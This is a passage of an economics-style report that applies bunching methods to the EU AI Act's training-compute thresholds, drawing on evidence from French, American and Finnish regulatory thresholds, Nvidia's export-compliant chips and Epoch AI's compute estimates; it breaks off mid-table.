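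Δt × z* / (1 − t − Δt) = 0.02 × 100,000 / 0.88 ≈ 2,273.

Kleven and Waseem call this the region of strictly dominated choice. Tastes can't explain why anyone is there, so the people in it must either not know the rule or be unable to adjust. Economists call these obstacles optimization frictions.

The share of people who did not respond is the number in the dominated region divided by the number expected there. In Pakistan this share was 50 to 80% among the self-employed and about 90% among wage earners. Researchers can correct for these frictions by dividing the excess mass by the share that did respond. This implies that the excess mass would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed, and about ten times larger among wage earners, if everyone had been able to adjust. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in the dominated region, which suggests that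 ignorance of the rules was a major reason people did not respond.

No range of training runs is irrational for every developer in this way, because a larger run makes a better model and the duties cost some developers almost nothing. A weaker version holds under the formula used earlier, V(z) = a ln z − pz, with compute at $16 million per 10^25 FLOP. If the duties cost every developer at least $0.5 million, none should train a run between 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. In the worked example, this bin holds four models where nine were expected, so 44% did not respond. If the same share of all developers with a reason to trim did not respond, about 14 runs would have moved without frictions, rather than eight.

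Frictions need not explain all four, since some of those developers may already have had a compliance team and seen no reason to shrink their training runs. The tax calculation doesn't have this problem, because everyone above the threshold pays the higher rate.

### Correcting for round numbers

Tax thresholds tend to be round numbers, and people like to report round numbers anyway. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands, with extra clusters at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000. Some also reported incomes that were round when divided by 12, presumably because they had estimated a monthly figure. Kleven and Waseem found no tax reason for this and attribute it to poor record-keeping, since people whose employers report their income did it much less. A researcher who ignored this habit would count the round-number reports at a threshold as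 a response to the tax.

The correction adds a term to the equation for each kind of round number:

cⱼ = polynomial + Σ ρᵣ × [1 if zⱼ is a multiple of r, otherwise 0] + γⱼ + error

The constant ρᵣ measures how many extra people report a multiple of r, such as 10,000. Researchers estimate it mainly from round numbers that have no notch. The counterfactual includes these terms, so it also has spikes at round numbers. If each comparable round number has 30 extra people and the notch has 100, only 70 count as a response to the notch.

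This works only if there are enough comparable round numbers without a notch. At low incomes in Pakistan the roundest numbers were all notches, so Kleven and Waseem left that range out of their full-sample analysis. They also ran a separate analysis of people who did not report incomes in whole thousands, for whom the problem doesn't arise.

AI data are poorly suited to the correction for round numbers. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are themselves very round, and there are few similar numbers to compare them with. The most useful comparison is 10^24, since 10^23 has a legal meaning of its own in the EU and very few models are near 10^27. A single comparison can't show reliably how many models cluster at a power of ten out of habit. Rounding matters because the EU's duties start above 10^25, so a model rounded to exactly 10^25 would count as below the threshold and look like avoidance.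 A researcher can at least check whether the result holds without the models listed at exact powers of ten.

People can also cluster at a legal threshold because it is a familiar reference point. Alosa describes a 2021 study by Seibold of 644 discontinuities in German pension benefits, which found that people's tendency to retire at the official retirement ages was on average seven times stronger than their response to purely financial incentives. Some developers might similarly treat 10^26 as a milestone to reach, which would put their models at or just above the threshold rather than below it.

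### The identification dispute

Econometricians disagree about whether bunching identifies the elasticity, that is, whether perfect data on bunching could determine it.

Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that bunching at a kink does not identify the elasticity. The pile of 2,000 people in the earlier example could come from 2 people per dollar over a range of $1,000, which implies an elasticity of 0.16, or from 4 people per dollar over a range of $500, which implies 0.08. The researcher cannot tell which is right, because the people whose incomes would show the density have all moved to the kink. In the equation B = h × Δz, both the density h and the income range Δz are unknown.

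They prove that for any income distribution with a pile at a kink, and any positive elasticity, some distribution of people's tastes would produce exactly those incomes. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same chart.

Defenders of the method, including Saez and Kleven, reply that a small kink moves people only a short distance, over which any smooth curve is nearly straight. Blomquist and colleagues consider this circular, because knowing that the distance is short requires knowing the elasticity, which the method is meant to estimate.

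To see how much the assumption matters, they used the same kind of 1960s US tax returns that Saez had used. They replaced the straight line with a weaker assumption, that the density of tastes inside the window lay between its values at the two edges. The elasticity could then be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144 with a window of $1,000 on each side of the kink, and anywhere from 0 to 1.516 with $4,000 on each side. Widening the window also raised the straight-line estimate, from 0.088 to 0.390.

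Notches are more informative in principle. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022) show in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* that a notch identifies the elasticity without any assumption about the shape of the distribution of tastes. Their method uses the empty range above the threshold rather than the excess number of people at it. The person at the top edge of that range is indifferent between staying there and moving down to the threshold, and only one elasticity satisfies this condition. For AI developers, the equivalent of the top edge is the size H, where V(H) − V(T) = D. A researcher who could see that the range between T and H was empty, and who knew V, could calculate D, the cost of the duties.

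However, the proof assumes that everyone knows the rule and can adjust, and holes in real data are seldom empty. Blomquist and colleagues accept the mathematics but, for this reason, doubt its relevance. They add that the size of the pile alone is no more informative at a notch than at a kink.

Bertanha and colleagues also show how estimates from a kink depend on the assumptions, by re-examining the Earned Income Tax Credit for self-employed married people. Assuming the density is a straight line gives an elasticity of 0.77. The estimate is 0.55 when they use only the quarter of the data nearest the kink, along with other information about the taxpayers, such as whether they had paid someone to prepare their return or given to charity. If they assume only a limit on how steeply the density can change, the elasticity is at least 0.48, with no useful upper limit. In a standard model of taxation,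 the best top tax rate is 37% if the elasticity is 0.77 but 48% if it is 0.48.

The height of the pile can be a misleading measure of the response. In their comparison with unmarried self-employed people, the unmarried group's pile was about six times larger, but its estimated elasticity was only 9% to 53% higher, depending on the method.

Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, points out that the standard method treats each year's choices as separate, although one year's choice often shapes the next. This problem affects notches too. Suppose a firm offers every worker the same percentage raise each year, and some turn it down to stay eligible for a benefit. Their next raise starts from a lower salary, so their incomes are lower than they would have been even when they are nowhere near the limit. If many people stay below the limit for years, there may be almost nobody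 above it to use in estimating the counterfactual. Training runs probably depend on earlier ones in the same way, since a developer plans its next model partly on what the last one cost and earned. Marx instead follows the same people over time and compares their growth rates. Two groups that start at different distances from the notch need different growth rates to reach it, so each group can be used to estimate how often the other would have grown at the rate that reaches the notch if the notch did not exist. To do this for AI, a researcher would need several well-measured models from each of many developers.

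### Detecting a response and measuring its size

Much of the dispute is about how large the response is, not whether there is one. Blomquist and colleagues agree that a pile at a kink shows that the elasticity is above zero, provided people's tastes vary smoothly. To detect a response, a researcher has to assume that the distribution would have passed smoothly through the threshold without the law, with no other rule starting there and no habit such as rounding drawing cases to it. The data must also be precise enough to show a pile.

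To count how many runs moved, economists must also assume a shape for the distribution inside the window, which they get from the polynomial. To infer what the duties cost developers, or predict what developers would do if the EU raised the threshold, they also need a model of what developers want and an estimate of how many were unable to respond.

The worked example shows how much these further assumptions matter. Kleven and Waseem estimate how far people will move to get below a notch in two ways. The first method divides the excess mass by the expected count near the threshold and corrects for the share that did not respond. In the example, it implies that developers would trim runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to duties costing about $1.1 million under the formula for V. The second uses the point where the hole ends, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the example, and implies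 duties costing $6.2 million. Kleven and Waseem regard the first method as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound, and find the first more robust. The same 114 models are therefore consistent with costs that differ by a factor of more than five, although both methods imply that some developers trimmed.

Whether developers keep their runs below the thresholds is a question of detection, so it is the easier kind to answer.

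### Testing for a jump

A researcher who only wants to detect a response can test directly for a sudden drop in the density at the threshold. Justin McCrary proposed the best-known test in 2008. It starts from a histogram with a bin edge on the threshold, smooths the counts separately on each side, and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the threshold. The test statistic is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

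where f₊ is the height just above the threshold and f₋ the height just below it. A value near zero means that there is no jump, and a large negative value means that the density drops sharply.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma published a later version of the test that doesn't use a histogram. They fit a smooth curve to the share of cases below each value, and the slope of this curve is the density. The researcher still has to choose how far from the threshold to look, but doesn't have to choose bins.

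Both tests rely on approximations that work well in large samples, but few AI models are near a threshold. With enough models to put about 20 on each side, the standard error of McCrary's θ is about 0.7, so the density would have to fall almost fourfold at the threshold for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

An exact binomial test suits small samples better because it uses only two counts and no approximation. The researcher takes a narrow window around the threshold containing n models and counts the k models below it. If nobody is avoiding the threshold, each model lands below it with some probability q, much like a coin toss. The probability of finding at least k models below is then

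P = Σ (from i = k to n) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

A small P means that chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split.

The choice of q matters because larger runs are rarer even without a law. In the earlier example, 16 models fell in the doubling below the threshold and 6 in the doubling above. The expected numbers were 12 and 10, so q is 12/22, or 0.545, and P is 0.065. Assuming that each side was equally likely, so that q = 0.5, would lower P to 0.026, which is below the 0.05 cutoff most researchers use for significance.

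A narrower window brings q closer to 0.5 but leaves fewer models. With only five, all must be below the threshold for the result to be significant at the 5% level (P = 0.031). Four out of five gives P = 0.19.

Jump tests can also miss bunching by developers that leave room for later training, because the density may not drop right at the line. The polynomial method can detect this bunching if the researcher lowers the bottom edge of the window, and the binomial test can if its window is wide enough to include the bunched runs.

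Finally, the binomial test assumes that the models are independent. A developer that releases three versions of a model from one pre-training run adds three entries to a database but chose the run's size only once. Counting all three would make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the researcher should count each pre-training run once.

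## Where has bunching been found at other regulatory thresholds?

Economists have found bunching at many legal limits, including some that impose extra duties but no extra tax on the people or firms that cross them. These duty-based limits are the most similar to a compute threshold, because a developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP faces testing, reporting and supervision.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

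A French company takes on many duties when it hires its fiftieth employee. It must set up a works council (a body of staff representatives) with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan, and send the labour ministry monthly details of its contracts. It also faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to count French manufacturing firms at each exact size. In 2000 the number fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so the researchers had a well-tested shape for the distribution expected without the threshold. The distribution of training runs by compute has no equally well-established shape.

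They fitted their model to 41,067 firms with between 10 and 1,000 workers. The excess of firms began at about 46 workers, and the shortage above the threshold lasted until about 59. In the model, a firm that could grow to 59 workers and bear the cost of the duties does just as well by staying at 49, about 17% smaller. A developer that cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 shrinks it by almost the same percentage.

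The duties were not very expensive. The researchers estimate that they add about 2.3% to labour costs for firms above the threshold, partly offset by a fixed saving. At the threshold, the net cost is only about a fifth of an average worker's annual pay, or roughly €6,700 for a firm with a wage bill of about €1.6 million. Even so, a simple chart clearly shows firms bunching just below the threshold.

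How clearly the bunching shows up depends on how researchers counted employees. The drop was sharpest in the tax accounts, which average the headcount at the end of each quarter. It was less clear in a count of everyone on the payroll on 31 December, and in one that converted part-time jobs into full-time equivalents. French law makes the threshold less clear still, since the labour, commercial, social security and tax codes define a firm's size slightly differently. Training compute has a similar problem, because the EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, while a public estimate may cover only pre-training.

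Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French tax figures were fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 12%. When they redrew their theoretical curve with much larger errors, typically a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the effect of the law became almost impossible to see. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores have even larger errors, a factor of 2.2 on average.

The researchers also used the companies' accounts to look for other signs of avoidance. Firms just below 50 employees were more productive than the trend for their size, as expected if some of them would otherwise have been larger. They also invested more per worker, and their staff worked about 3.6% more hours a year. Firms with 49 employees were more likely to stay the same size, with 12% still at exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% for firms with 47 employees and 2% for firms with 52. The nearest equivalent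 in AI would be a developer that releases one model after another just under 10^25 FLOP.

A firm that reports 49 employees may have more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility. Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting explained much of the bunching, because employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison, and in 2009 France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. They added that a firm has no reason to falsify its investment and working hours as well. AI developers face no comparable inspection of the training compute they publish.

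Bunching has been weaker at thresholds in other countries. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India in which firms grew more slowly just below a threshold but the overall distribution of firm sizes changed little. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement or errors in the employment data could be responsible. So a law can change what firms do without producing visible bunching, even in records of thousands of firms.

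### US companies and the value of their shares

American securities rules often depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company with a float of $75 million or more has generally had to have an outside auditor check its internal financial controls. From 1992 to 2008, companies with floats below $25 million could disclose less about their business, and since 2012 newly listed companies below $700 million have had some temporary exemptions.

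Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected float figures from listed companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2018. At all three thresholds, the number of companies dropped abruptly just above the line while the rule was in force. There was no bunching before a rule began, after it ended, or at placebo thresholds, which are values with no legal meaning that the researchers tested in the same way.

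These comparisons make it much harder to attribute the bunching to something other than the law. A preference for round numbers, for example, would have caused bunching in every year. Researchers can also compare AI models from before and after the EU's compute threshold, but training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so most models from before the law were far smaller than 10^25 FLOP and provide little evidence of what would have happened near the threshold without it.

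Companies lowered their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, and did not change their operations. An AI developer would probably also look for the cheapest adjustment, which might be moving some work to a stage of development that doesn't count toward the legal threshold.

Economists disagree about how much this bunching reveals about the cost of the rules. Ewens and colleagues estimated that the disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1% of its market value. They relied on a separate estimate of what it costs a company to carry too much debt, then used surveys and audit fees to extend the result to companies far from any threshold. Columbia Business School later reported 4.3% for the median company, but only 1.2% to 1.8% near certain thresholds.

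Dharmapala's *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* tested only the $75 million line, using about 161,000 observations from the same kind of filings. A later paper on the same line, *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, reports no detectable pile from 1993 to 2002, a modest one from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. This evidence casts doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden. The paper also notes that the size of a pile isn't enough to estimate the cost of the rules, because nobody observes what companies spend to keep their float down.

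Because the bunching disappeared after 2009, a researcher who combined all the years would find a weaker average effect and miss that the response was concentrated in the early years, while one who looked only at recent years would find almost none. Tests of compute thresholds could avoid this mistake by splitting AI models by year, but each group would then contain only a handful of models.

### Finnish businesses and the cost of paperwork

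Finnish businesses with revenue below €8,500 don't have to file for value-added tax (VAT). Owners who stay below this threshold avoid the paperwork and possibly some tax, so either incentive could cause bunching there.

Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen separated the tax motive from the paperwork motive in a 2019 study of all Finnish firms, which Alosa summarises. Before 2004, a business that crossed the threshold faced a sudden jump in tax as well as the paperwork. From 2004 to 2009, a relief scheme made the tax increase more gradual but left the paperwork in place. From 2010, filing became easier. The researchers used the amount of bunching in each period to estimate how strongly owners respond to tax and what the paperwork cost them before and after 2010.

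Ignoring the cost of paperwork gave an estimated revenue elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for a cost of about €1,300, or about 15% of a year's revenue for a business at the threshold, reduced the estimate to 0.016, which means that owners barely responded to the tax itself. Most of the bunching came from owners avoiding the paperwork.

The AI laws impose compliance costs but no tax, so the Finnish result supports the idea that compliance costs alone could cause bunching. It also suggests measuring the effect by comparing periods when the threshold stays the same but the duties change. Illinois will create such a change in 2028, when its yearly audits begin for large developers above 10^26 FLOP. If large developers began to cluster below 10^26 only after that date, the audits would be a likely reason.

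### American charities that fall out of the data

American charities are exempt from income tax but must file a yearly return. Until 2008, those with gross receipts below $100,000 could file a shorter form if their assets were also below a limit. A charity just above the receipts threshold had to file the longer form but paid the government nothing extra.

Marx found more charities than expected just below $100,000 in the national records of these returns. By the standard method, the excess was about equal to the number of charities that would normally have had receipts up to $600 above the threshold. But the shortfall above the threshold was nearly 70% larger than the excess below it, so some of the missing charities hadn't simply moved below the threshold.

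Marx followed individual charities over time and found that many had disappeared from the data, most likely because they filed late or not at all. This response was at least as important as the bunching. Marx also found that some charities that held their receipts down in one year stayed smaller afterwards, so the rule affected them even when they were no longer near the threshold.

Both effects bias the standard method, which overstated the bunching by a factor of two or three. If charities are missing above the threshold, the fitted curve is too low both there and just below it, so an ordinary number of charities just below the threshold looks like a surplus.

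Marx confirmed the problem in simulations based on American household incomes. No households in the simulated data bunched, but some above an invented threshold of $40,000 were missing. The standard method found statistically significant bunching more often than it should have, even when only a small share of households was missing.

Developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP and publish nothing about their compute are like charities that don't file. They leave the gap described earlier, and they could also make a pile appear below the threshold even if nobody had trimmed a run. Comparing the size of the gap with the size of the pile, as Marx did, would give some warning of this, but with few models the difference would have to be large to be detectable.

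### German retirement ages

People can also respond to an official number because it is official. In Seibold's study of 644 German pension discontinuities, people responded about seven times more strongly to the three official retirement ages (early, full and normal) than to financial incentives alone.

According to Alosa, Seibold attributes the difference to how the government presents these ages. A person who hears that 65 is the normal age to retire may take it as advice, even if working another year would pay well.

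A compute threshold could have a similar influence inside a company. Managers might tell engineers to stay below 10^25 FLOP because the number is in the law, without working out what the duties would cost. There would then be more bunching than the cost justified, and a researcher who inferred the cost from the amount of bunching would overestimate it.

### Chips built to fit under export limits

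The clearest example within AI involves chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes a second.

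Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but slower connections. It also sold them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection limit, so that a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls. The A800 and H800 both scored above that, as did the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Within three months Nvidia had launched the RTX 4090D in China, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384.

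| Chip for China | What the limit applied to | Limit | Original chip | Chip for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 600 (A100) | 400 |
| H800 | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 900 (H100) | 400 |
| RTX 4090D | Processing score | 4,800 | About 5,285 (RTX 4090) | About 4,707 |

The RTX 4090D is only 2% below the limit. The A800 and H800 appear further below it, but the 2022 rule also counted a chip's ordinary link to the rest of the computer. That link adds 128 gigabytes a second for the H800, bringing its total to 528, or 12% below the limit.

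Three chips are enough to show, without a statistical test, that Nvidia designed products to stay within the export limits. Nvidia publishes exact specifications that its customers can check, and the limits applied to the same quantities. Most importantly, each chip has an original version on sale elsewhere, which shows what Nvidia would have sold without the limits. When an AI developer trims a training run, there is no original to compare it with. Nvidia also said openly that the A800 met the government's test, whereas an AI developer has no reason to announce that it had planned a larger run.

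Nvidia's chips show that an AI company will redesign a product to fit a numerical limit, and how quickly it can do so. They are weaker evidence about how developers would respond to the AI Act, because Nvidia stood to lose sales in a whole country, whereas a developer above 10^25 FLOP can still sell its model in the EU if it carries out the extra duties. The A800 also illustrates that companies tend to give up only what a rule measures. Nvidia kept the chip's processing speed and slowed the connections between chips, which mattered less to many customers.

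### What the compute data lack

The French, Finnish and American studies used official records of thousands of firms or charities over many years. The data on AI models are less official, cover fewer models and span fewer years.

| Threshold | Cases | Where the values come from | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| French labour duties, 50 employees | 41,067 manufacturing firms in the main sample | Tax accounts | 1995–2007 |
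| US disclosure rules, $25 million to $700 million | A few thousand listed companies | Companies' annual reports | 1994–2018 |
| US charities' short form, $100,000 | Charities in the national records | Annual returns | 1991–2007 |
| Finnish VAT, €8,500 | All Finnish firms | Government records | Before 2004 to 2015 |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | A few dozen models above the line in Epoch AI's 2025 list | Developers' statements and outside estimates | Duties since August 2025 |

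Ewens and colleagues considered even a few thousand companies a small sample for bunching analysis. Share prices also move a company's float for reasons outside its control, which makes bunching harder to see. They therefore chose an estimator that compares the share of companies below each value, instead of counting companies in narrow bins. A similar approach would suit AI data, but it can't make up for having so few models.

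Official records also matter because firms had to supply the figures. AI developers can choose whether to publish their training compute, and those with something to hide are probably the least likely to do so. Researchers also had years of data, so they could see bunching appear when a rule began and fade when it ended, or follow the same firm as it approached the threshold.

The French result depended on having many firms. If the researchers had drawn only 100 of their 41,067 firms at random, their fitted power law implies that roughly five or six would have had between 46 and 59 employees, the whole range in which the regulation visibly distorted firm sizes. With so few firms, chance could easily have hidden the drop at 50 or created one at 55.

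## How are public estimates of training compute made, and how wrong can they be?

The largest public source of figures on training compute is a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its staff rely on what companies publish and on their own estimates. When a model is close to a threshold, a small error in its figure can put it on the wrong side.

### The database

Epoch AI's database held more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, the oldest from 1950, according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week and tries to add major ones within about two weeks of release, but warns that some will be missing. It marks a model as notable if the model improved on the best result in a recognised test, has over 1,000 academic citations or a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost more than $1 million to develop.

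For the EU threshold, the most useful part of Epoch AI's data is a separate 2025 list of 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, with a reason for each. Inflection-2, made by the American company Inflection AI, is the only one whose developer announced the total. For eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's video generator Veo 3, Epoch gives no figure and judges only that the model is probably above the threshold. Epoch counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer releases from it, as a bunching test requires.

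The list's newest entries date from about May 2025, and figures for later models are scarce. In September 2026, Epoch AI still gave xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though companies had since released many models that were more capable. Either Epoch had not updated the page or outsiders could not tell how much compute the newer models took.

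### Estimating from chips

If outsiders know which chips a developer used and for how long, they can calculate

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It reportedly used about 25,000 A100 chips, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Suppose that the chips ran for 90 days at 35% of their peak of 312 trillion operations a second. The run then took

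25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the figure on Epoch's list. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that explains these methods, gives the same typical range for utilisation as Rahman and colleagues, 30% to 50%. Over that range, the 90 days would give anything from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

An outsider who guesses wrong about the number format used in training can also double or halve the compute estimate, because recent chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

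### Estimating from the model's design

Epoch prefers to count the operations directly where it can, because this avoids guessing the utilisation. A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter, one of the internal values that training adjusts. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. This gives

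training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count, and a developer may not disclose how many there are.

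Erben and colleagues compared 23 models for which Epoch had one estimate based on the chips and another based on the model's design. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so two careful estimates of the same well-documented model can easily differ by more than the trim in the running example.

### Estimating from cost

Some developers reveal roughly what a training run cost, and outsiders can divide that by the price of compute to estimate how much it used. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If the cost was $30 million, that would buy 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25, but only 1.9 × 10^25 at the $16 million assumed in the earlier examples. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10^25, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.

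The assumed price of computing can determine whether a model's estimate falls above or below a threshold. Epoch estimated that Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its known cost and the rates of Scaleway, a cloud provider. If Mistral paid slightly over 10% more than the rate Epoch used, the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

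### Estimating from test scores

When a developer publishes too little for any of these calculations, Epoch imputes the model's compute from its scores on standard tests (benchmarks). For each benchmark, Epoch plots compute against score for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve, since scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near the maximum. It uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. If three benchmarks gave 1.2, 1.8 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be 1.8 × 10^25.

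Small differences in benchmark score can correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose doubling compute raises a benchmark score by three points. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 operations would then lower the score by only one point, which the developer could recover with slightly better training data.

Epoch AI checked the method by leaving models with known compute out of the curve fitting, then estimating their compute as if it were secret.

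| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Whole Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
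| Whole Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error, a factor of 2.2, is uncertain because the test covered only six different models. Its 90% interval is 1.1 to 5.0.

The direction of the errors matters more for a bunching test than their average size. Five of the seven estimates were too high, including those for all four models between 10^24 and 10^25. The estimates for the two models closest below the EU threshold, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were both well above it. Epoch has the true figures for these two, so the database records them correctly. But if Alibaba had kept the details of Qwen-2.5 72B secret, the model could have been listed as above 10^25.

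Better algorithms are a likely reason for the overestimates, since a curve fitted to older, less efficient models overstates the compute used to train a newer one. Epoch tries to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others and the figure would probably have been too high.

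It also does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and may score higher than their training compute would suggest. Most leading models now work this way, so the method probably covers a shrinking share of new releases.

### What the confidence labels mean

Each entry in the main database has one of three confidence labels, which Epoch AI defines as 90% intervals. The last column below shows the interval each label gives for a model listed at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

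| Label | Error in either direction | Range for a model listed at 9.5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | 9.5 × 10^23 to 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | 3.1 × 10^23 to 2.9 × 10^26 |

Even with the best label, a model listed between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 could be on either side of the EU threshold. But many estimates are more accurate than their labels suggest. "Confident" also covers models whose developers reported everything directly, and each label reflects the least certain of three figures: training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. A model whose compute is well known can therefore have a poor label because the amount of training data is uncertain.

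The 2025 list labels nine of its 33 models "high-precision", none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It labels GPT-4 "low-precision", while the database documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, because the details of its training came from secondhand reports.

### How the data can create or hide a cluster

Epoch made its list to find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it searched harder for those than for smaller models. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips for very large runs (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and looked only briefly at the other developers in its database. To find models from less familiar companies, it checked benchmark tables for models that scored at least as high as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese models it used a slightly lower cutoff,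 examining those that scored above models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

This search could easily have missed a smaller developer's model at 9 × 10^24 and was more likely to find one at 1.5 × 10^25. Missing models could hide a real cluster just below 10^25. The search could also create a jump in the number of models at exactly 10^25 that has nothing to do with the law.

Epoch also identified 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 operations but that could be above it. For some, the range of Epoch's estimate includes 10^25. For others, Epoch has no estimate and listed the model because it ranks high on a leaderboard and its developer has enough resources to exceed the threshold. Counting all 22 as just below the threshold might create a false cluster, and dropping them might remove a real one.

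The way a single model's compute is estimated can also affect whether it appears just below a threshold. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 had probably used at least as much compute as the 10^25 reported for Inflection-2 because it did better on a range of benchmarks.

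That reasoning is plausible, but a better model does not always need more compute, and any figure based on Inflection's 40% depends on the estimate for GPT-4. In the GPT-4 calculation above, raising the utilisation from 35% to 42% would put Inflection-2.5 at 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. The model could be on either side, and Epoch's estimate is exactly 10^25.

Both Inflection models are on Epoch's list because it includes models at exactly 10^25 FLOP, which the AI Act treats as below the threshold.

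Some models are missing from the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that unannounced models can't be included and that others appear only some time after their training. Epoch also lacks compute figures for many of the models it lists. For 2023 it counted 70 notable models, excluding those built on another listed model, and had compute figures for 44. Gaps like these could produce the false missing mass described earlier.

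Researchers also miss models if they count only notable ones. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The total is uncertain too. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be. The problem is probably much smaller at 10^25, where a run costs about $7 million even at Heim and Koessler's price, well over the $1 million that makes a model notable. It is likely to grow as the largest models get bigger, though, because Epoch's coverage is thinner for models far smaller than the largest of their time.

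### What the law counts

The legal total differs from the one in Epoch's database. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues proposed counting only computation that directly changes the released model's parameters or creates training material tied to the model's current state.

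The two approaches differ most on synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model. They agree more closely on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

| Computation | Does the Commission count it? | Would Erben and colleagues count it? |
|---|---|---|
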